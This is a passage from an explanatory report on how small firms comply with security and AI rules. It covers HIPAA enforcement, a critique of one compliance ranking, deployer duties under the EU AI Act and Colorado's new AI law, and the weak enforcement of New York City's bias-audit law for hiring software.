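The evidence that the certificate works is encouraging but not conclusive. The British government says that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The certificate may not have caused all of that difference, because careful firms are more likely to apply, just as careful merchants are more likely to return their questionnaires. Small firms also get some insurance with the certificate, so the certified group may include many low-risk firms that would not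 otherwise have bought a policy and would rarely claim on one. The official evaluation of 2024 relied heavily on the opinions of certificate holders, most of whom were confident that the controls protected them.

A more convincing study would follow firms that needed the certificate for a contract and compare them with similar firms whose customers did not ask for it. The contract rule would make this possible, because some of the firms that needed it would never have applied on their own.

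### Medical practices without a risk analysis

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, comes closest to what most people think of as regulation. It applies to almost any medical practice that bills insurers electronically, however small. A federal regulator, the Office for Civil Rights, can investigate and fine a practice directly. Serious violations can lead to prison.

One of its basic duties is a risk analysis. A dental practice with six staff has to work out where it keeps patients' data, what could go wrong, and how likely and harmful each problem would be. It then has to reduce the risks it has found. The government offers free software to help, so the practice mostly spends staff time, as a florist does when filling out a short questionnaire.

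In audits in 2016 and 2017, the regulator found that only 14% of the healthcare organisations it checked had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks, and about 6% had managed those risks properly. The rule had by then been in force for more than ten years. The audits covered organisations of various sizes, so the shares among small practices may well have been lower.

The regulator has since focused on enforcing this duty, including against small providers. In 2025 it settled with Vision Upright MRI, a small Californian imaging company, for $5,000 after an unsecured server exposed the records of more than 21,000 patients. Northeast Surgical Group in Michigan paid $10,000 after a ransomware attack. Neither had done an adequate risk analysis. Each agreed to let the regulator monitor it for two years, which probably costs a small practice more than the settlement payment.

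The odds of a penalty are very low. Park and Hastings count 22 HIPAA penalty cases in 2022 among an estimated 2.5 million to 3 million organisations, or about one in 125,000. Suppose a small practice would pay $90,000, well above either of those settlements:

$90,000 ÷ 125,000 ≈ $0.72 a year.

The florist's expected fine for a card breach was about $2 a year. Even a regulator with the power to imprison people gives the dental practice no more financial reason to comply than Visa gives the florist. Professional duty to patients or fear of losing a licence may make the dentist care more, but neither seems to have produced many risk analyses.

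Both systems also usually act after a breach. The regulator tends to get involved once a practice has reported one, and the card investigator once thieves have used the stolen card data. An owner who has had no breach has probably never heard from either.

### Why Park and Hastings' ranking fails

Park and Hastings, by contrast, credit stronger enforcement for the higher figures under government rules. They compare Verizon's 32% for PCI DSS with 92% for HIPAA, 87% for the EU's GDPR and 70% for NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive for important services such as energy and transport.

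They calculated the HIPAA and GDPR rates from the number of penalties:

success = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties in a year ÷ organisations covered).

This formula gives 100% compliance if a regulator fines no one, zero if it fines one organisation in every 10,000, and a negative figure if it fines more. If the US health regulator fined 300 practices a year, the formula would put compliance at zero.

HIPAA penalty cases fell from 22 in 2022 to 13 in 2023, and the calculated success rate rose from about 92% to about 95% because the formula treats fewer penalties as better compliance. Park and Hastings use these scores to argue that strong enforcement works.

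The multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary as well. Park and Hastings say that it expresses the result as penalties per million organisations, but it gives penalties per 10,000. The choice decides the ranking:

| Multiplier | HIPAA, 2022 | GDPR, 2022 | PCI DSS, from Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 91–93% | 87% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 12–27% | −34% | 32% |

With the largest multiplier, PCI DSS comes out ahead of both laws. Nothing about any of the firms has changed.

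Direct evidence on the two laws is much less favourable than the formula. The official audits found adequate risk analyses at 14% of healthcare organisations. For the GDPR, Park and Hastings themselves cite research by the software company Talend, which found that 30% of organisations in 2018 and 42% in 2019 could answer a person's request for their data within the one-month legal limit. They suggest that compliance improved later, and point to surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which at least 90% of business leaders said companies should respect online privacy. Those surveys did not ask whether the leaders' own companies answered data requests on time.

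The NIS2 figure of 70% is a share of EU member states, not of firms. The directive requires each state to pass its own law, and Park and Hastings counted the states that had done so. Four of the 27 had by the deadline in October 2024, and eight had by May 2025. The 70% is a projection that 19 would have done so by the end of 2025, more than a year after the deadline. The directive's fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover apply to companies, so they cannot explain why a parliament passed a law.

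The other half of the comparison, the size of the penalties, also has little to do with small firms. Park and Hastings calculate the largest possible fine for a company with Meta's revenue of $134.9 billion. For PCI DSS they use reported fines of up to $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. This leaves out the charges for card issuers' losses, which came to $13.3 million in the Genesco case alone. By their numbers, NIS2's maximum fine is about 300 times HIPAA's as a share of revenue, yet HIPAA has the higher success rate. They attribute this to HIPAA's other sanctions, such as public disclosure and the loss of a professional licence. That may be right, but they compare only four rules and have a measured compliance rate for only one, which is too little evidence to show it.

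Their criticism of the banks is sounder. They argue that acquirers have a commercial reason to go easy on their own customers, and the surveys of acquirers support this. They recommend an independent authority to monitor merchants and publish which ones comply. Publication would let customers see whether a florist complies, though probably few would look. Finding enough independent assessors would be harder. The Pentagon could not find enough for some share of 120,000 small contractors, and the United States has about 5 million small merchants.

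## What AI laws require of small deployers

Neither the EU nor Colorado exempts a firm from its AI law for being small, but most of the duties have yet to begin. The EU's rules on high-risk systems, which cover the recruitment agency's screening software, now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They won't apply to software already on sale by then unless its maker significantly redesigns it. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect, and a narrower one starts on 1 January 2027. The agency's staff could perform many of these duties, such as telling applicants about the software, but they probably couldn't check it for bias.

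### What the EU changed in 2026

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. Lawmakers said the delay was justified because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

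| Start date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and the duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

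The AI literacy duty survived in a weaker form. It originally required firms to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI to use it sensibly. Lawmakers said this burdened smaller firms in particular, and the European Union now requires firms only to "take measures to support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. A florist whose assistant writes adverts with a chatbot still has to do something, perhaps spend half an hour showing the assistant what the chatbot gets wrong. The Commission must publish practical examples. The Act's list of EU-wide fines omits this duty, so any penalty depends on national law.

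The Omnibus left most of the transparency duties unchanged, according to the law firm Steptoe. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says it gave extra time only to providers whose systems generate images, sound, video or text and were on the market before August 2026. They had until 2 December to mark that output as artificial. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic fakes of existing places and objects as well as people. A florist who advertises with an AI-made picture that makes the shop look grander than it is may therefore have to label the picture. If the florist's website has a chatbot, the provider has to design it so that customers know they are talking to a machine.

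The recruitment agency gets little from the transparency rules, but other laws already apply to it. The AI Act bans using software to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, which may include rejecting 270 applicants without a recruiter looking at them.

### An exemption for software already on sale

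A change to the rules for older products matters more to the agency than the delay. High-risk duties will apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a provider first sold its screening software in 2025, an agency that starts renting it in 2028 could be exempt.

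The amended article does not define a significant change. Replacing the model that produces the scores presumably counts, and rearranging the screen does not. Most changes fall between these examples, and the agency can't see them. Its clearest sign of a significant change would be new instructions and a CE mark, the label by which a provider declares that its product meets EU rules.

AI products change quickly, so the exemption for systems launched before the deadline may not last long for most of them. But it gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. Under the AI Act, a small firm can also reduce its paperwork by keeping its old software. The card networks created the opposite incentive when they moved the cost of counterfeit fraud to merchants, which made old equipment the expensive choice.

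### The agency's duties, one by one

The Omnibus did not change the list of duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text, and the European Commission's *Article 26* adds a short summary. The Act's high-risk list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts tools that perform only narrow procedural tasks, unless they profile people, so software that scores applicants almost certainly counts as high-risk.

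The table assumes that the agency's software is not exempt as an older product.

| Duty | What the agency has to do | Who could do it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the software only as the provider's instructions allow | The recruiters, if the instructions are short and clear |
| Human oversight | Put a competent, trained person in charge, with authority to overrule the ranking | The owner can appoint someone, but only the provider can explain the scores |
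| Input data | Make sure that data it controls, such as job descriptions, is relevant and representative enough | A recruiter can judge relevance; few could judge representativeness |
| Monitoring | Watch how the software performs, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it seems dangerous | A recruiter for obvious faults, the provider for hidden bias |
| Logs | Keep the software's automatic records for at least six months, if the agency controls them | The provider, by storing them automatically |
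| Telling applicants | Inform people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | The agency, with a sentence on the application form |
| Telling workers | Inform staff and their representatives before using such a system on them | The owner, but only if the software also assesses the agency's own staff |
| Helping the authorities | Cooperate with regulators' action on the system | The owner, with documents from the provider |

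If data protection law requires the agency to write an impact assessment, the agency must also use the provider's information to write it. A consultant could write the assessment, or the provider could supply a draft for all its customers.

The provider's instructions will determine how much work the agency has to do. If they require the recruiter to read a sample of rejected applications, the agency must comply. A cautious provider might tell customers to review every application, which would protect the provider but defeat the purpose of the software. An agency that kept reading only the top 30 would then be in breach.

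Human oversight is probably the duty that is easiest to meet only on paper. The owner can appoint an overseer quickly, but the Act requires someone with competence, training, authority and support. In a 12-person agency, that person is likely to be a recruiter with vacancies to fill. The recruiter can overrule a low score only after opening the application, but the agency rented the software to avoid opening most applications.

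### Why one agency would struggle to spot bias

Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants for a job have a gap in their work history, and the gap is unrelated to how well they would do the job. Fair software would put about three of them on a shortlist of 30, but about one time in six it would shortlist only one or none. The recruiter therefore can't conclude much from a single vacancy about whether the software is fair.

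Over twenty vacancies, fair software would shortlist about 60 applicants with gaps, and software that halved their chances would shortlist about 30, a large enough difference to detect. But somebody would have to check 6,000 applications for gaps, which would take 50 hours at 30 seconds each. A provider with hundreds of customers could run the same test once, on far more data, and fix the fault for all of them.

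Unlike career gaps, ethnicity and disability usually don't appear on a CV, and data protection law restricts the use of data about them. The Omnibus lets deployers use such data to detect bias where this is strictly necessary, but they must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep records and delete the data afterwards. The European Union says that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias, and an agency of 12 people seems unlikely to use it.

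The reporting duty has the same weakness. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "serious incident" includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the software unlawfully marked down disabled applicants, the agency would have to tell the provider immediately and then the authorities. But the agency would first have to discover the breach, and few rejected applicants would know enough to report it.

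### When the agency becomes the provider

An agency that takes on the provider's duties has a much bigger problem. It would need a quality management system, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the product meets the rules, and a CE mark, and would have to register the system. A deployer takes on all this if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
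- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The agency could put its name on someone else's product without realizing it, because many small firms rent software that carries the customer's logo. An agency that offers clients "our candidate-matching tool" may have done so. A contract can assign the duties to the software company instead, but the agency has to know to ask for this.

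Changing the purpose of an ordinary system may be even easier. If a recruiter at a 12-person agency pastes 300 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best 30, the agency is arguably using the chatbot for a purpose its maker never intended. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. On a plain reading, the recruiter's request could make the agency the provider of a high-risk AI system. The wording also leaves room for a regulator to decide that typing a question does not change the product's purpose. I don't expect regulators to demand a CE mark from such an agency, but it would be in a weak position if an applicant complained.

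If a firm takes over a provider's role, the original provider usually has to help it by handing over documentation, explaining known faults and giving technical access. The Omnibus describes this help in more detail. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, which would leave the agency with the provider's obligations but without the documentation.

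### Who must assess the effect on people's rights

The Act also requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It probably does not apply to the agency.

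Other small firms may not escape. A private clinic might count as providing a public service, and a letting agent who uses AI to judge whether a tenant can afford the rent may be assessing creditworthiness. The letting agent would have to describe:

- how, when and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee the system
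- what the firm will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The firm must then send the result to the national authority on a standard form, a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must produce, possibly with an automated tool. The firm can reuse parts of its data protection assessment and, in similar cases, rely on the provider's existing assessment. A provider could therefore do most of the assessment once for all its letting agents, who would add a few lines about their own offices. As with the card questionnaires, a letting agent might learn very little from a form that somebody else has filled in.

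### Relief for small firms, mostly small providers

The Act treats firms as small or medium-sized if they have fewer than 250 staff and a turnover or balance sheet below a set limit. The Omnibus extended much of their special treatment to a new class of "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits for this new class as fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

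Most of this relief helps firms that build AI. It includes shorter technical documentation, quality systems scaled to the firm's size, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. An agency that only rents software needs none of these. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on deployers' duties, with particular attention to small firms, but sets no date for them. It also simplifies the rights assessment, which the agency does not have to make.

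The lower cap on fines is the relief that applies directly to the agency. A large company faces a fixed maximum or a percentage of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small firm faces whichever is lower. For an agency with €1.5 million in yearly turnover, the difference is enormous:

| Breach | Maximum for a large company | Maximum for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €105,000 |
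| Breaking a deployer's high-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €45,000 |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15,000 |

These are maximum fines, and member states set the detailed penalties, which can include warnings. They must also consider whether a small firm would survive the fine. A €45,000 fine could still take a year's profit from an agency of that size. Neither the rights assessment nor the literacy duty is on the list of breaches that carry EU-wide fines, so a letting agent who never sends in the form faces only whatever penalty national law provides.

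The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, so an agency in London that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Dublin has much the same duties as one in Paris.

### Colorado's first law and its exemption

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme, and write yearly impact assessments. They also had to publish a statement about the systems they used, notify people before a decision, and explain unfavourable decisions.

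The 2024 act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from the risk programme, the assessments and the public statement. Such a firm had to use the system as the developer intended, could not train it on the firm's own data, and had to pass on any impact assessment the developer supplied. It still had to take reasonable care, notify people and explain its decisions.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators had worked on revising it since it passed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and had already postponed its start to 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge went ahead, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The challenger was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new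 law was due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's case could delay it too.

### The new law has no exemption by size

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado who uses a covered system, with no minimum staff or revenue. It also drops the 2024 act's risk programme, impact assessments and general duty of reasonable care for everyone. The bill therefore removes both the small-firm exemption and the duties it covered, and a small firm is probably better off than before.

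Some kinds of business get special treatment, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. A Colorado dental practice covered by HIPAA is exempt from most of the act when it treats patients, though it must tell them in a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The ordinary duties apply if the same practice uses software to choose a receptionist. Lenders can mostly rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires. A letting agent who scores tenants gets no such help, because the act covers decisions about residential leases.

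The act covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, for example by ranking or scoring, as long as the influence is more than trivial. The agency's software clearly does this. It would not be covered if it only summarised applications for a recruiter and made no recommendation.

A general chatbot is harder to classify. The act excludes chatbots if nobody intends to use them for such a decision and the terms of use forbid it. A recruiter who asks one to rank applicants intends that use, so the agency is probably covered. But the chatbot's developer owes the agency information only if it marketed, configured or sold the product for such decisions. As in the EU, a recruiter who improvises with a cheap chatbot takes on duties without getting the documents needed to perform them.

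| Duty from 1 January 2027 | What the agency has to do | Who could do it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Tell applicants that it uses the software, and how to learn more | The agency, with a prominent notice beside the application form |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Describe the decision, the software's role and the applicant's rights in plain language within 30 days | The software, by automatic email, once someone has written the text |
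| Further information on request | Give the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data | The developer, which has to supply the facts |
| Correction of data | Explain how applicants can see their data and correct mistakes | The agency |
| Human review on request | Have a trained person reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable | Only the agency's own recruiters |
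| Records | Keep evidence of compliance for three years after each decision | The software, by storing it automatically |

Four of the six duties are simple to build into recruitment software. For a vacancy with 300 applicants and one successful candidate, an agency would have to send up to 299 explanations. Doing this by hand for every vacancy is nearly impossible, but software could do it with almost no effort. A developer that adds this feature could bring every customer most of the way to compliance, though each agency would still have to check that the email describes what its recruiters do.

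### The work that stays with the recruiter

Human review can't be automated, because the act requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply accept the software's output. The reviewer must look at the relevant evidence, such as the CV, and be able to understand the software's intended use, its limits and the main factors behind the result.

The time this takes depends on how many applicants ask for a review. Suppose the software rejects 270 people and each review takes 20 minutes. If one in 100 asks, the agency has about three reviews, or an hour's work. If one in ten asks, it has 27 reviews, or nine hours' work. A recruiter could read all 270 CVs in that time, at two minutes each, so the software would save no time. The phrase "commercially reasonable" may allow an agency to limit reviews, but it is unclear by how much.

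The reviewer may also lack information. Developers must provide a general account of the system's uses and limits, instructions for human review, and the information deployers need for their notices. These requirements do not expressly include the main factors behind each score, which the reviewer needs to know. A developer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the agency if it withholds information the agency needs for its notices.

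The act also protects small firms by voiding any contract term that makes one party cover the liability another incurs through its own discriminatory use of such technology. A developer can't use its standard contract to make the agency pay for the developer's mistakes, and courts divide the fault between them. Merchants have had no such protection in the card system, where acquirers used contracts to pass on the networks' charges. The agency can still buy insurance, but it can't rely on the developer to pay for the agency's mistakes.

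### One enforcer and a 60-day warning

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Rejected applicants can't sue under the act, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the office must send a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. It can skip the notice for firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. An agency that has never heard of the law therefore faces little risk under the act until it receives a notice.

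The penalties could be severe after that. The act treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado's consumer protection law allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each consumer. If the agency failed to explain 270 rejections, the maximum fine would be $5.4 million for one vacancy. A court is unlikely to impose that on a firm of 12 people, but Colorado has no equivalent of the EU's cap on fines for small firms.

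The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. The department has to write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, so firms may have no time to read the rules before they must comply. From January 2028 the attorney general has to report each year how many cases the office has brought against deployers, how many chances to fix a violation it has offered, and how many firms failed to take them. Few regulators publish that much, though the reports won't show how many firms comply.

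### Duties for small employers in other states

Other US states mostly add AI duties to existing employment law. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or discipline. It also forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The state's human rights law applies even to employers with one worker. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent before using it.

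California's civil rights rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five staff and to agents who screen applicants for them, so they would cover the recruitment agency if it filled jobs there. Firms must keep the data from these tools for four years. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions are more demanding, but they generally cover only firms that have revenue above about $26 million or trade heavily in personal data, which leaves out most small firms.

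An agency that recruits in several states therefore has to follow the strictest version of each duty or keep track of the differences. It would need to keep records for three years in Colorado and four in California. If it also fills jobs in New York City, it would have to check whether that city's rules on bias audits apply. A software provider could handle much of this with a setting for each state, but a recruiter using a general chatbot would have to do it alone.

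## The first compliance record under an AI law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it has enforced the rule since July 2023. A few months later, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers their software.

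### What the agency would owe in New York

Suppose the recruitment agency uses its screening software to fill a job at an office in Manhattan. The city's Local Law 144 then applies to it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city body that enforces the law, lists the duties in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023):

- An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year.
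- The agency must publish a summary of the results, with the date it began using the software.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it on them.

The department's guide mentions no minimum number of staff. The law covers screening as well as the final choice, but not searches of a CV database for people who haven't applied. The provider doesn't have to audit its own product, although it may hire an auditor on its customers' behalf. If nobody does the audit, the agency has broken the law and faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

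For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the software selected divided by the share for the most selected group. If the software shortlists 18 of 150 men (12%) and 12 of 150 women (8%), the impact ratio for women is 8% ÷ 12% ≈ 0.67. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method deserves investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

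As with career gaps, one vacancy is far too little data. Software that ignored sex when shortlisting 30 of the same 300 applicants would still give one sex a ratio below 0.8 more than half the time. The agency would also have to ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity, because the department doesn't let auditors infer them.

The law addresses this by letting employers pool their data. An agency using the software for the first time can rely on an audit of other customers' data, but after that it must contribute its own. If there still isn't enough data, the auditor can use test data. So one audit, organised by the provider, could serve hundreds of small agencies.

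An audit depends on the software provider's cooperation. Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to its training data and inner workings, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city put the duty on employers partly because it has power over them but not over software companies based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. The rules also don't specify whether an audit covers only the software or the recruiter's decisions too. An agency whose provider won't help must either stop using the software in New York or break the law.

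### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job applicant's perspective. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked every document the students found, and the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. This turned up two more audit reports.

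| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. Some had posted the same report as their software's provider, so the 18 employers had only 13 different reports between them.

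The notice figure is probably too low. The law lets employers email notices to people after they apply, and the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see any notices sent that way.

The audit figure may be too high. Before the main study, the researchers had found audit reports at 14 employers and added those employers to the list they sampled from. They drew 391 of the 511 names at random, so about 11 of the 14 would have been in the sample. Some of the 14 would have been on the list anyway because they hire Cornell graduates. But if none had been, the researchers found only about seven reports through the students and the emails among the other 380 employers, or 2%.

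### Why silence proves nothing

The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. So two employers can use identical software and only one of them has to audit it, because the duty depends on how their recruiters work, which outsiders can't see.

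The agency's recruiters read only the top 30 of 300 applications. The software's ranking is the only factor for the other 270, so the law pretty clearly applies. But the owner could honestly believe that it doesn't, because a person chooses everyone who gets an interview.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have finished an audit and chosen to keep it private.

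Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports said the law did not apply to them. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

The true compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers had to publish an audit, which nobody knows. The table shows how the rate changes with that number for the 267 employers with openings in the city, assuming that all 14 that published an audit had to.

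| Share of employers using covered software | Employers that owed an audit | Share of those that published one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | All |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

New York has no list of employers that use hiring software. Even the worst measurements of card security don't have this problem. An acquirer processes its merchants' payments, so it knows which merchants take cards and can count the ones that haven't returned a form.

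Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and that employers file their audits in one public place. Colorado's new law partly meets the first proposal, since it covers software that has more than a trivial influence on a decision.

### Why an employer might hide a finished audit

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. Wright and colleagues point out that a federal discrimination case or a private lawsuit can cost much more, and that lawyers may advise clients to risk the fine instead.

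The published audits are about what one would expect if employers were doing this. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios are below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have at least one ratio below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't answer when the researchers asked why, though it may simply have stopped using the software in New York.

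The published numbers are closer to the auditors' impression than they look. Each report contains about 30 ratios, and a single low one puts a tool below 0.8 "somewhere". The nine low ratios could in principle come from nine of the 13 reports. The auditors' accounts of clients who paid for an audit and didn't publish it are therefore better evidence of hiding than the ratios.

The reports also omit 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous applicants, because auditors may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exclusion makes statistical sense, since a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable, but it leaves out the people employers know least about.

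### Two complaints in two years

The department has mostly waited for complaints. It received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance blog.

The design of the complaint system explains a lot of this. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the software, the notice they received and the violation they suspect. An applicant who received no notice won't know the software's name, or even that the employer used any. Wright and colleagues' students, who had training and knew what to look for, clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audits, and often didn't find them.

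People who did try to complain could easily have failed. State auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The financial threat to an employer was correspondingly small. Suppose 1,000 employers in the city were breaking the law, which is a guess, and the department received one complaint a year. If every complaint led to a month of fines at the top rate, or $45,000, each employer could expect to lose

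$45,000 ÷ 1,000 = $45 a year.

That is more than the $2 a florist could expect to lose in card fines, but an independent audit surely costs much more than $45.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

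Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had already published an audit, so these were the employers that had taken the law most seriously. Their potential violations concerned the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company posted the results. If each of the 17 potential violations involved a different company, more than half of the 32 had one, but a single company may account for several.

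The department did not use the workbook it had written for these reviews, or consult the city's technology office, in any of the 32 reviews. By comparison, the scanning services that certified a faulty online shop had at least detected many of its faults.

Six months earlier, the previous commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been no significant number of complaints.

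Commentators disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, help from the technology office and closer reviews of published audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to research why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that looks only at complaints and published audits would see very little evidence even if most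 employers were breaking the law.

### What changed in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive, though mainly about other laws. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, under President Biden. In March he reported more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). When he testified again in May, the department's authorised staff had risen from 484 to a record 561, but the number of people working there had fallen from 425 to 409.

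Both testimonies list many enforcement actions against delivery apps, a solar company, a storage company and others. They include a case that recovered almost $1 million from three employment agencies that charged jobseekers illegal fees. Neither testimony mentions Local Law 144.

Levine may doubt the value of this kind of law. In an April speech on companies that set prices from personal data, Levine (2026), in *Remarks as Prepared*, rejected the idea that more disclosure "or so-called transparency tools" can solve large imbalances of power, and argued for clear rules such as minimum pay. Local Law 144 mostly requires disclosure. An enforcer with those views might assign the new staff to laws that prohibit specific conduct.

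Other signs point towards more enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. WilmerHale defends companies in such cases and gains from the warning, but the larger budget and a new data analysis division make the warning credible.

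### How far this applies to small firms

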